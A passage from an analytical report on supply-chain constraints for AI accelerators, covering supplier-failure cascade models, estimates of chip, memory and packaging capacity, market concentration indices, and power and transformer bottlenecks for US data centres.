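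The simulation uses two definitions of a possible replacement. The loose definition counts any firm that shares a product with the failed supplier, which makes large suppliers look easier to replace than they are. Robert Bosch Korea, for example, lists 101 products, but its recorded deliveries to Beijing Hyundai consist of two engine electronics items, which a maker of door modules can't supply. The strict definition therefore requires the replacement to make a product similar to the one lost. This reduces the typical number of candidates from about 31,000 to 830. It also raises the average number of other firms that fail after a well-connected supplier does, from 3 or 4 to about 16.

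The number of alternatives also largely determined which customers failed. Where the lost products had the fewest substitutes, 29.9% of customers failed, compared with 4.4% where they had the most. The customer's size and its dependence on the lost supplier mattered little. A statistical model using only those two factors predicted which customers failed no better than chance.

A supplier's number of customers still matters because it determines how many firms are exposed. But a ranking by number of customers identified only 18 of the 50 most damaging suppliers. Including customers further downstream raised this to 20, and adding the availability of substitutes raised it to 32.

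Some of that improvement comes from the method itself, because the ranking and the simulation measure substitutes in the same way. The database names the products on only 6.3% of the links, so the researchers filled in the rest by sampling from each supplier's product list. The strict definition made cascades between 1.2 and 18 times larger, depending on how they sampled and how similar two products had to be, so we can be fairly confident about the direction of the effect but not about its size.

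Rolf and colleagues also simulated a regional shock with the same geography as Japan's 2011 earthquake. In about 34% of the failures that followed, the firm had lost two or more suppliers, compared with 21% when the initial failures were random, because suppliers in the same region tended to fail together.

### Applying this to AI accelerators

A literature search found no simulation of firm failures in the supply chain of AI accelerators. The nearest is probably *Modeling Supply Chain Interaction and Disruption* (Feng, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which simulates cascades among Chinese firms that make or use chips for cars. *ReflectiChain* (2026) uses a stylised semiconductor supply chain with ten members as a test bed. *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (2026) covers AI-related chip firms, but it forecasts their revenue, inventory and profitability one and two quarters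 ahead and does not simulate supplier failure.

*Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (Köse, Diem and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial map of the semiconductor industry. The researchers used a language model to extract semiconductor firms' suppliers, partners and owners from the firms' archived websites. The resulting network links more than 1,300 firms. Within it, Nvidia and TSMC rise in betweenness centrality, a measure of how often a firm lies on the shortest path between two others.

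High betweenness on this map is weak evidence that a firm is a chokepoint. In the car simulation, betweenness did not improve predictions of damage based on a firm's number of customers, because a failure spreads to all of those customers at once and doesn't follow shortest paths. The map also has no sales volumes and contains only relationships that firms choose to publish. TSMC was missing from the web archive, so the researchers had to collect its press releases separately.

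The main lesson for the accelerator supply chain is to rank sets of suppliers as well as single firms. ASML and TSMC would top any list of single failures. An analyst could set them aside, as the Ecuador study did with its riskiest firms, and then rank pairs of the remaining firms. An obvious place to start is the inputs that TSMC buys from two or three competing suppliers. The random search becomes useful for larger sets or for networks with many more component makers.

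Supply chains with slack are the most likely to contain pairs of suppliers whose joint failure causes a much larger loss than the sum of their separate failures. High-bandwidth memory had little slack in 2025, so losing two of its makers would have caused a loss roughly equal to the sum of the separate losses.

Ecuador's numbers do not apply to AI chips. The model assumes that a supplier with a small market share is easy to replace, but a chipmaker may need months to test and approve a new source for even a minor material, so the model would underestimate the damage from single failures. It also leaves out inventories and timing, so it would overestimate the damage in the first weeks or months, when firms can use up stocks and look for alternatives. The model measures lost production, which for accelerators means fewer new chips, not the loss of chips already installed.

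A useful simulation of accelerator supply would therefore need data on each supplier's stocks, approval times and spare capacity. It would also need data on cross-border sales, which one country's tax records cannot fully provide.

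## Measured capacity in logic, memory and packaging

Chip suppliers rarely publish their spare capacity, so outsiders have to estimate it from company accounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the most detailed public attempt, which estimates the share of the world's leading-edge logic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging that went into accelerators designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

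### From chips sold to components used

Epoch AI first estimates how many of each chip were sold in a quarter. Designers report revenue by division, not by chip, so Epoch AI divides revenue by estimated prices.

Designers also hold unsold chips, which have already used up components. Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing the part of inventory it attributes to accelerators by the manufacturing cost per chip, about $3,480 for Nvidia's H200. It then adds chips that went unsold because of export rules. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of its H20 chips in 2025, which at manufacturing cost comes to 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Independent reports gave the same number, so the cost estimate for that chip is probably about right.

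A chip's components are made months before the chip is sold. For its headline figures on 2025, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC made the logic about 16 weeks before the chip shipped and packaged it about 8 weeks before. The designer must also have had the memory by the time of packaging. On these assumptions, the logic in chips sold in 2025 came from wafers that TSMC made between about September 2024 and August 2025. The quarterly accounts use a lag of 10 weeks for logic because they count a wafer when TSMC finishes it, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives 12 weeks. Because the industry is growing fast, a longer lag matches the same chips to a period with less supply, so they make up a larger share of it.

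The next step converts chips into components. A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and yield is the fraction of dies or packages that work.

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

memory in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package wastes the logic and memory inside it. Epoch AI puts die yields at 50% to 85% for the newest processes and packaging yields at 95% to 99% for the mature version of TSMC's CoWoS process.

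An accelerator like Nvidia's B300 has two large logic dies and 288 gigabytes of memory. The other numbers in this example are invented but plausible. A logic wafer holds 60 dies, enough for 30 accelerators. With a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 95%, the wafer produces about 20 working accelerators, so each uses about a twentieth of a logic wafer. If 15 packages fit on a packaging wafer, each working accelerator uses about a fourteenth of one. At $12 per gigabyte, its memory costs about $3,600, including the memory lost in failed packages.

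The table compares the supplies needed for a million of these accelerators with Epoch AI's estimates of world supply in 2025. The packaging total is calculated from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia used 377,000 packaging wafers, or about 59% of supply.

| Component | Used by a million accelerators | World supply in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (3 to 5 nm) | 50,000 wafers | 3.8 million wafers | 1.3% |
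| Packaging (CoWoS) | 70,000 wafers | 640,000 wafers | 11% |
| Memory (HBM) | $3.6 billion | $35 billion | 10% |

Nine million of them would use nearly all the packaging and memory, but only about 12% of the logic.

### Where the supply figures come from

TSMC publishes its revenue from each generation of wafers. In the last quarter of 2025, it earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. Dividing by an estimated price of $20,000 per wafer gives 400,000 wafers, or 445,000 worldwide, assuming that TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis put TSMC's own 3-nanometre shipments that quarter at 385,000, slightly below the 400,000 calculated here.

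For memory, Epoch AI estimates the size of the HBM market by dividing one maker's HBM revenue by its estimated market share, so the result is sensitive to that share. Micron reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue in one quarter of 2025, which implies a total market of about $10 billion if its share was 20%, or $8 billion if it was 25%. Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more, which it checks against Micron's statements that the market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

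Packaging has the weakest data because TSMC does not disclose its capacity. Epoch AI interpolates linearly between year-end estimates from industry publications, which rise from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. These match the figures in Nenni's industry forum post, *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, which labels those for 2025 and 2026 as estimates.

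Epoch AI gives each uncertain quantity a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation 10,000 times with a new random value for each quantity. The published estimate is the median result, with a range that contains the middle 90%. Because the values are drawn independently, errors in different inputs tend to cancel out. If several inputs come from analysts who rely on the same rumours, their errors won't cancel, and the true uncertainty is wider than the published range.

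### Three figures for packaging in 2025

Epoch AI has published three different figures for how much of the world's packaging capacity the four designers used. Its headline figure for 2025 was over 90%, but the figure was 87% for the year in its quarterly accounts and 80% to 85% in its May 2026 post.

The quarterly figures explain most of the difference. The designers used 98% of capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded quickly, and the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. The May post describes these later quarters, while the figure of 87% averages all four quarters of 2025. The headline figure covers a period that began around November 2024, when TSMC had less capacity, so it is a share of 580,000 to 625,000 wafers rather than 640,000. The designers used about 560,000 wafers in 2025, which is 87% of 640,000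 and about 93% of the midpoint of the lower range.

The supply estimate is at least as uncertain. The low year-end figures imply that TSMC could package about 600,000 wafers in 2025, and the high ones imply about 690,000. The same 560,000 wafers would be 93% or 81% of capacity, so "over 90%" is too precise. The contrast with logic is much more certain. Even if the world made only half as many leading-edge wafers as Epoch AI estimates, the four designers would have used less than a quarter of them.

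Epoch AI compares its estimates with those of other analysts, and most agree closely. For example, JP Morgan put Nvidia's use of packaging in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, against Epoch AI's 187,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because SemiWiki, the site that hosts Nenni's forum post, supplies both capacity figures for the calculation and some of the market shares used to check it.

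A high share doesn't prove a shortage, either. Epoch AI measures the supply of HBM by its makers' revenue, which leaves out any memory they could have made but didn't. If AI designers were the only customers, their share would be 100% even with half the production lines idle. The evidence that HBM was scarce in 2025 is instead that SK Hynix and Micron had sold their whole output for the year, and that Nvidia was ordering components early to secure them.

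Packaging supply is measured by capacity, so a share of 84% could mean that some lines were idle. But the remaining 16% also includes designers that Epoch AI does not track, stocks at partner firms and errors in the estimates.

### From packaging to memory to 3-nanometre logic

Packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then raised its capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 by the end of 2025, and memory became scarcer. The four designers' share of HBM rose from about 64% in the last quarter of 2024 to 97% a year later. Newer chips have more memory, with 288 gigabytes in a B300 compared with 80 in an H100. US export controls had also removed most Chinese buyers from the market. Memory grew from 52% to 63% of the four designers' spending on components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%, according to Epoch AI.

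Memory was still very scarce in late 2026. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) reports that Samsung had sold all the HBM4, its newest HBM, that it expected to make in 2027, and SK Hynix put demand for HBM at about twice the supply. Micron had commitments for more than 75% of its planned output for fiscal 2027, according to The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028* (2026).

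Memory makers have a reason to predict long shortages, since worried customers accept higher prices and longer contracts. Their forecasts also change. In October 2025, SK Hynix expected HBM supply to stay tight through 2027 (Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix*, 2025). A year later, it forecast a memory shortage until 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). The contracts are better evidence than the forecasts, because Micron's customers have backed their long-term agreements with financial pledges of $32 billion.

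Estimates of packaging capacity for 2026 differ widely. Nenni's post gives 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for TSMC. In March, Zeng (2026), of the market research firm IDC, reported a target of 125,000. In June, another research firm, TrendForce (2026), relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's estimate of 120,000 to 140,000, plus 50,000 to 60,000 at partner firms. The newest estimate, which Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites through TrendForce, is over 106,000 for 2026, with a target of 227,000 for 2027. Some of these may be annual averages and others year-end figures.

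All of them imply rapid growth, and the newspaper report that TrendForce relayed in June forecast that the packaging shortfall would shrink from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware describes signs that packaging is still tight: TSMC is considering a price rise of up to 20%, and the wait for new equipment has lengthened to as much as eight months. Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to its Blackwell chips, may also take up to seven times as long to test as the generation before Blackwell, so more packaging capacity may not mean proportionally more finished chips.

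Logic is the newest constraint. Most accelerators of 2025 used TSMC's 5-nanometre family. In 2026 Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving to 3 nanometres, where their chips compete for capacity with phone and PC chips that have not yet moved to 2 nanometres. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027 (The Decoder, *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, 2026).

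These shares are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's accounts. Even at TSMC's late-2025 pace, 60% of its 3-nanometre output in 2026 would be about 960,000 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used only about 380,000 leading-edge wafers of all kinds in 2025. Their use may have more than doubled in a year, or SemiAnalysis may be including other products, such as the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers, or both.

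Growth rates also suggest that logic is becoming scarcer relative to packaging. Zeng puts TSMC's target for 3-nanometre capacity at 165,000 wafers a month, about a quarter more than the 133,000 implied by Epoch AI's figures for late 2025. By contrast, the estimate of 106,000 for packaging is 60% above its late-2025 level. TrendForce points out that packaging is cheaper to expand because it does not need EUV machines, which cost over $150 million each. TSMC plans to open its second Arizona plant in the third quarter of 2027 and an additional 3-nanometre plant in Taiwan in the first half of 2028, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

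Memory is probably still the main bottleneck in late 2026, with 3-nanometre logic close behind. Published shortfalls are not enough to rank the bottlenecks, because a designer that is short of logic may still order memory for chips it cannot make. HBM demand of twice the supply can't be compared directly with a packaging gap of 10% or 20%.

### Can AI designers outbid phone makers?

Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint" in 2024 and 2025. AI designers could get more logic by outbidding other customers, whereas getting more memory or packaging required new capacity. Apple, one of those other customers, probably used more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than the four AI designers together.

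The reallocation of 3-nanometre logic wafers from smartphones to AI accelerators has begun. SemiAnalysis sees smartphones as the source of additional capacity and calculates that a quarter of the wafers now meant for phones would be enough for about 700,000 Rubin accelerators. The memory shortage helps to free these wafers because it raises the price of phones, so people buy fewer and phone makers need fewer wafers. Samsung expects phone shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026.

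TSMC's revenue from smartphone chips rose 10% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, rose 22%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Higher prices or the usual autumn phone launches may explain part of the increase for phones, so it doesn't show that phone makers received more wafers.

If AI takes 86% of 3-nanometre output in 2027, outbidding other buyers can add at most the remaining 14%, and any further growth has to come from new factories. Moving to another manufacturer would take years. Samsung and Intel are behind TSMC at 3 nanometres, and designers choose a process one to three years before production, as TrendForce's analysts explain in UDN's *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺*. Phones moving to 2 nanometres may free some 3-nanometre capacity. The 2-nanometre process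 brought in 8% of TSMC's sales in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3% in the second, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

The same argument applies to memory more than Epoch AI's comparison suggests. Finished HBM has few buyers outside AI, but memory makers produce it on the same kind of wafers as the ordinary memory in phones and PCs, and they have already moved capacity from ordinary memory to HBM. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, so the switch reduces total memory output. If Epoch AI had measured AI's share of all memory wafers, the figure would be far below 90%. Logic is a looser constraint than memory mainly because a chip factory can switch customers faster than a memory maker can switch products.

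### Substrates and other materials

An accelerator also needs a substrate, the small board that connects the package to the rest of the server. Advanced substrates use a glass-fibre cloth called T-glass. TrendForce's analysts say that the long packaging shortage has spread to substrates and key materials. Nvidia noticed early and reserved T-glass, substrates and circuit boards along with its memory and packaging. Google and others were slower and had plenty of some parts but too few of others, which limited their output.

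The shortage is good evidence that a cheap part can delay production of an expensive chip. Epoch AI estimates that substrates, power components and other small items together make up only about a tenth of component costs. But there are no public capacity figures for substrates or T-glass comparable to those for logic or memory, so it isn't possible to say how many more accelerators would have been built without the shortage.

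TSMC is also adding suppliers of interposers, the silicon bases that carry the logic and memory inside a package. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make them in the United States under a five-year contract worth $2 billion, with production increasing from the first half of 2028.

### Concentration on a single scale

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how few firms or countries supply each input, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). This index comes from competition policy. It adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

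HHI = 10,000 × (share₁² + share₂² + share₃² + …)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 10,000 for a market with a single supplier and 2,500 for one with four equal suppliers. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same value.

| Layer, July 2026 | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
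|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | about 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu calls this pattern a gradient, in which concentration rises from the services customers use towards the physical inputs. Further upstream, gallium production scores 9,804 because China makes about 99% of the world's supply.

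Concentration and scarcity are separate properties. In the invented supply chain used earlier, logic has one maker and an index of 10,000, while memory has three makers and an index of about 4,300, yet memory is the bottleneck. The index is calculated from suppliers' shares of capacity, so it doesn't show which input has too little capacity to match the others. The real industry showed the same pattern in 2025, when HBM became scarcer than packaging even though packaging was almost twice as concentrated. Akimitsu gives no index for electricity and describes the slow process of getting a grid connection as its constraint.

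Concentration is a better indicator of chokepoints. If TSMC stopped packaging, the world would lose about 90% of its packaging capacity until others could expand. If the largest HBM maker stopped, the world would lose about 57% of its HBM capacity. These figures are the leaders' market shares, which are easier to interpret than the index. The index also omits dependencies that layers share, such as the need for ASML's machines in both logic and memory.

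EUV lithography has the highest score, but little public evidence shows whether its supply now limits accelerator production. Epoch AI's accounts do not cover ASML's deliveries. Memory customers have reportedly offered to pay for EUV machines, which suggests that some factories are short of money or machines. TSMC has said that by July 2026 its expected equipment needs had grown to 1.9 times its original estimate, but that figure covers all kinds of equipment.

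Akimitsu also separates the risk of higher prices from the risk of losing an input. A small rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product by the same percentage multiplied by the input's share of total cost. Packaging is 15% of component costs, so the 20% price rise that TSMC is reportedly considering would add about 3% to the cost of an accelerator's components. A 20% rise in memory prices would add nearly 13%, and the same rise for gallium would add almost nothing. But nobody could make the chip without packaging or gallium.

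The index values are less exact than they look. The packaging figure of 8,100 comes from squaring a single estimate of TSMC's share, 90%. A share of 85% would give about 7,200, and 95% about 9,000. Akimitsu labels each figure by source quality and marks the cloud figure as a proxy because it uses companies' revenue instead of their installed computing power.

A larger problem with the gradient is that Akimitsu counts firms for chips and cloud services but countries for minerals, and counting by country usually gives a higher index. The index for developers of frontier AI models is about 500 by firm and over 5,000 by country. For HBM, firm shares of 57%, 22% and 21% would produce the published 4,174. By country, the two South Korean makers would count as one supplier with nearly 80% of the market, and the index would rise to about 6,600. Part of the jump between chips and minerals therefore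 comes from the change of unit. The pattern also has exceptions among minerals, such as copper mining, which at 1,206 is less concentrated than cloud computing.

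## Power supply, data-centre sites and cloud regions

TSMC sends specialists to American data-centre projects to check how far construction has got and whether electricity is available, according to the Russian outlet ServerNews. The company considers their findings before expanding its factories, because a customer without a powered building can't use more chips.

### From the power plant to the chip

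Transmission lines carry electricity at up to hundreds of thousands of volts, because less of it is lost as heat at high voltage. The core of an accelerator runs at about one volt. A large power transformer at the edge of the site makes the first big reduction, and smaller transformers and converters make the rest. Switchgear, which includes switches, circuit breakers and fuses, isolates a fault before it spreads. During an outage, batteries keep the servers running until backup generators start.

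Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat, so the cooling system has to remove heat about as fast as the site draws power. If cooling stops, the accelerators slow down and then shut off to prevent damage.

The developer also needs permission to build, to connect to the grid, and often to run generators or draw water. *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites*, by researchers at the American institute RAND, judges locations on energy supply, the energy system, supporting infrastructure, environmental factors, and governance and community considerations. Most of these would be ANDs in an AND/OR diagram, because even a site beside a power plant is unusable if the county refuses permission to build.

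The invented developer's 100,000 accelerators draw 100 megawatts (MW) by themselves. Suppose the processors, memory and network equipment around them add 40%, and cooling and conversion losses add 20% to that. The site then draws

100 MW × 1.4 × 1.2 = 168 MW.

Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA). A site's load in MVA is slightly higher than its load in megawatts because some of the current does no useful work. At a typical ratio of 0.95 megawatts per MVA, the site needs 168 ÷ 0.95 = 177 MVA. Two 100 MVA transformers can carry that, but if one fails, the other can supply only about 56% of the load. Training throughput would fall roughly in proportion, unless the operator could run all the chips more slowly on less power. A third transformer removes this risk, but large transformers are hard to get.

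### How long each part takes

Transformer lead times passed 160 weeks in 2026, according to Balaraman's Reuters report *US power companies face long waits for transformers amid data center surge* (2026). *The Great Power Up*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives shorter lead times for large transformers, and the trade outlet Techstrong IT gives longer ones. The figures probably differ because of transformer size and whether the buyer had already reserved a place in the factory's schedule. For grid connections, *The sprint*, by the bank Rabobank, gives 36 to 84 months, and *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the think tank CSIS, reported waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia.

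| Item | Wait in the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre building | 1–2 years | Rabobank |
| Gas or diesel engines for on-site power | 1–3 years | Foley & Lardner |
| Large turbines | 2–4 years | Foley & Lardner |
| Large transformers | 1–3 years; up to 5 | Foley & Lardner; Techstrong IT |
| Grid connection | 3–7 years | Rabobank |

A site's opening date depends on the input with the longest wait, even if a different input has the smallest capacity and so limits the industry's output. If a developer orders everything today and expects the building in 18 months, the transformers in 37 and the grid connection in 60, the site opens in 60 months. If the developer instead uses on-site engines that arrive in 24 months, the site opens in 37 months, when the transformers arrive. To open sooner, the developer would have had to order the transformers earlier. Some buyers do order early.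 Balaraman reported that Roseville Electric Utility, in California, buys equipment five years ahead. Early orders protect the buyer from delays but make other buyers wait longer.

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates the 2026 shortfall at about 15% for power transformers and 8% for substation equipment, as cited in *Ameryka chce wygrać wyścig o AI*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Transformers above 100 MVA are the scarcest. For one American data centre, Hitachi Energy flew two transformers, each weighing more than 80 tons, from Poland to Chicago on one of the world's largest cargo aircraft. Manufacturers rarely ship such equipment by air, so the customer must have highly valued the weeks saved.

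Data centres are competing with the rest of the economy for this equipment. The energy institute RMI notes in *Solving the Gridlock* that new factories and electric heating also need it. Utilities need it too, to replace ageing units. In the United States, 55% of distribution transformers in service are more than 33 years old, according to Webster and Willey's *Powering AI* (2026).

Wood Mackenzie forecasts that the largest cloud companies' sites will need 9,395 of one common type of small transformer in 2030, up from 1,573 in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. Their annual demand for medium-voltage switchgear rises from 786 units to 4,698 over the same period. Demand for these and the other items listed grows almost exactly sixfold. Wood Mackenzie has probably multiplied a standard equipment list by expected growth in capacity, so the unit figures add little independent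 evidence that the companies will build that much capacity.

### RAND's study of electrical equipment

In June 2026 RAND published *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus*, a study of the electrical equipment that AI data centres need and the effect of supply problems on American power capacity by 2030. A later brief, *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*, summarises the method and results.

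The study covers three ways of getting power to a site: the grid, including its power plants and transmission lines; on-site equipment such as batteries; and temporary on-site generation. The industry calls temporary generation bridge power because it runs a site until full grid service begins.

The researchers listed 220 components. Of these, 113 belong to the grid (61 for generation and 52 for transmission) and 107 to on-site systems, including 44 for backup power. They did not make a separate list for temporary power. They scored the critical components on an indicator that combines several signs of trouble: few suppliers, few importers, volatile trade and falling imports. Finally, they used case studies and threat scenarios to estimate how much capacity a disruption would remove.

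Generation equipment generally scored worse than transmission equipment. The most vulnerable generation components include steam turbines, gas turbines and batteries, and the most vulnerable transmission components include conductors, large power transformers and circuit breakers.

In the scenarios, disruptions to key grid components reduce net available capacity in 2030 by roughly 7% to 31%, compared with a case without additional delays. Disruptions to battery components reduce effective on-site capacity by about 8%. The scenarios are illustrative, and RAND attaches no probabilities to them in the brief. *How Much More Power Can the U.S. Grid Provide for AI?* (RAND, 2026) separately estimates net additions of 33 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. Losing 7% to 31% of that would remove between 2.3 and 10.2 GW, enough for about 14 to 61 sites like the invented developer's.

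The component scores are a weaker guide to chokepoints than the scenarios because the scores rely on import data, and customs codes often don't match the equipment. For example, RAND's entry for geothermal wells, one of the most vulnerable components on its list, uses the code for drilling and production platforms. In their October 2026 *Response to Request for Information on Securing the United States Bulk-Power System*, submitted to the US Department of Energy, Arciniegas Rueda, Patel and Andujar Lugo recommended using such data only to choose components for closer study, because a warning sign does not confirm a shortage.

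One supplier reportedly provided over 95% of US imports of hydraulic turbines in 2025, but only hydroelectric plants need these turbines, and a data centre can use electricity from another source. Steam turbines are a more serious concern because nuclear, coal, geothermal and many gas plants, which seem like alternatives to one another, all depend on them.

RAND's most useful finding for this purpose is that avoiding the grid does not avoid its supply chain. Many of the same components go into both grid and on-site power. The algebra of minimal cut sets shows why this matters. Suppose a site can use the grid, which needs generation (G), a connection (C) and a transformer (T), or its own plant, which needs a generator (E) and the same kind of transformer. If each letter stands for the loss of that input, the site has no power when

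(G + C + T)·(E + T) = T + G·E + C·E

is true. The second power source protects the site from a failed connection, but the shared transformer remains a single point of failure. The formula is too pessimistic if the on-site plant can use smaller transformers that other factories make.

### Does power limit AI growth?

The dispute about electricity is whether a shortage reduces the number of accelerators in operation or only changes where they are and what their owners pay.

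In March 2025, CSIS called access to electricity "the binding constraint" on expanding computing capacity. Webster and Willey wrote in June 2026 that electricity was already a bottleneck for American data centres. Slow construction supports this view. Techstrong IT reports that analysts expected 12 GW of American data-centre capacity to open in 2026, but only about a third was under construction. ServerNews reports that half of the data centres were under construction as of June. The figures may differ because one counts capacity and the other counts sites, but a project that had not started by mid-2026 is very unlikely to open that year.

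By the estimates in the previous section, the world's packaging capacity in 2025 was enough for about nine million accelerators of the B300 type, which would need about 15 GW at the 1.68 kilowatts per accelerator assumed above. If only 4 of the 12 GW expected in the United States opened on time, those sites could hold about 2.4 million accelerators. Others could go to data centres in other countries or replace old servers in existing buildings, so most of the chips would not necessarily be left without power. But American construction delays are large enough to matter for the whole industry.

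Delays in connecting to the grid support the same conclusion. A developer can finish a building in one to two years and then wait several more for a connection. RAND reached its estimate of 33 GW by starting with the 1,086 GW of generation and storage planned in the United States, then allowing for abandoned projects, plant retirements, and sources that operators can't count on when demand peaks. Headline totals of planned power plants are therefore a poor guide to how much power a new cluster will get.

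The opposing case is that AI developers can pay to avoid the queue. Rabobank finds that speed drives their choices and that they are turning to on-site power even though it costs more. The invented site uses about 1.47 million megawatt-hours a year at full load, which would cost $88 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. If its 100,000 accelerators cost $40,000 each and last five years, they lose about $800 million of value a year. Paying double for electricity for five years would cost an extra $440 million, which is less than the value lost if the chips sat idle for one year. The saving is smaller if the developer can delay the chip order instead, but a high electricity price alone is unlikely to stop a training cluster.

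Developers can also offer to use less power when the grid is under strain. If the hypothetical site ran at half power for 100 hours a year, it would lose about 0.6% of its annual computation. The grid operator could then connect the site without building enough capacity to supply it fully during those hours. This arrangement suits training runs better than chatbots, because no user is waiting for a reply during training.

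Reforms could add much more. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* estimates that better rules for grid connections, such as letting new plants share an existing connection that is not fully used, could add roughly 65 to 130 GW by 2030. RAND's *To Meet AI Energy Demands, Start with Maximizing the Power Grid* (2025) calculates that delaying half of planned plant retirements would keep 22 GW available, and that adding batteries to solar and wind farms could provide up to 30 GW. These figures can't be added together because several of the measures help the same projects. They are also estimates of what governments and utilities could do, unlike the figures for queues and construction, which record what has happened.

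Utilities have signed construction or supply agreements for 183 GW of data centres, according to T&D World's *Data Centers Project to Pump $65B into Electrical Equipment Market Despite Challenges*. Wood Mackenzie, whose analysis the magazine reports, expects about 95 GW of demand by 2030. So an agreement doesn't guarantee that a data centre will be built and powered, though it is better evidence of a serious project than a press release.

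If a lack of power had become the main limit, cloud companies would be delaying their orders for accelerators. ServerNews reports that TSMC has checked its customers' sites and still expects demand for chips to exceed supply. Memory makers have also sold much of their output for 2027. This suggests that chips were still a tighter constraint than power on the industry as a whole in late 2026. This evidence isn't conclusive, because buyers order chips many months before installing them and may be too optimistic about when their buildings will open.

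There is good evidence that power delays many individual American sites. The evidence that those delays have reduced the world's total computing power is much weaker, since a company may install the same chips elsewhere, including abroad. A count of accelerators in warehouses would settle more of this dispute than Epoch AI's assumed gap between chips sold and chips in operation.

### When approvals are a shared dependency

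Two sites with separate buildings, transformers and power plants can still depend on the same official decision. RAND's estimates for 2030 show how important one grid operator's approvals could be:

| Region | Net additions from grid projects (GW) |
|---|---|
| Texas (ERCOT) | +59 |
| Rest of the United States | −26 |
| Total | +33 |

The rest of the country loses capacity because plant closures there outweigh openings. ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid, and about 32 GW of its gain comes from "forecast additions", which RAND bases largely on growth in requests to connect to the grid. California's grid operator and PJM, whose territory includes Virginia, have paused new requests, so RAND includes no forecast additions for them. Pausing new requests in Texas as well would put up to 32 GW at risk, almost the entire national gain, even if turbine and transformer production continued without disruption.

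The damage from a pause depends heavily on the exceptions. Another 30 GW of the Texan additions comes from projects already active in the queue, which could continue if the pause applied only to new requests but would be at risk if it stopped all approvals. If the pause covered connections for data centres rather than power plants, new generation could still arrive and sites with their own power could open, but sites that needed the grid would have to wait or move to another state. The length of the pause also matters. Three months is shorter than most equipment queues, so a developer could wait for its transformers during the pause and lose no time.

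Federal decisions can apply more widely than those of one grid operator. On 26 August 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14421, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*. The order allows the Department of Energy to block or set conditions on purchases of foreign-made grid equipment that the department links to certain foreign entities and to listed security risks, according to the National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026). The order also covers software and maintenance services.

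The order does not ban all foreign equipment, and the department can approve a purchase subject to security measures. The order generally does not cover transactions before 26 August, though the department can act retroactively in specific circumstances and may set conditions on equipment already in use. The department was still collecting comments on the order's scope in September and early October.

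The effect could be large because China supplies nearly 30% of US imports in some categories of transformers and switchgear and over 40% of battery imports, according to figures that Rzeczpospolita attributes to a Johns Hopkins University researcher. For low-voltage transformers and battery storage systems, the share is more than half, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Power Surge* (2025). These are shares of imports rather than of all US purchases, so they overstate how much supply a ban would remove. But large transformers are already in short supply, so even a partial ban could delay otherwise unrelated sites. The order could also reduce a different shared risk, since its stated concerns include remote access to grid equipment and disruption of the electricity system.

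### Cloud regions

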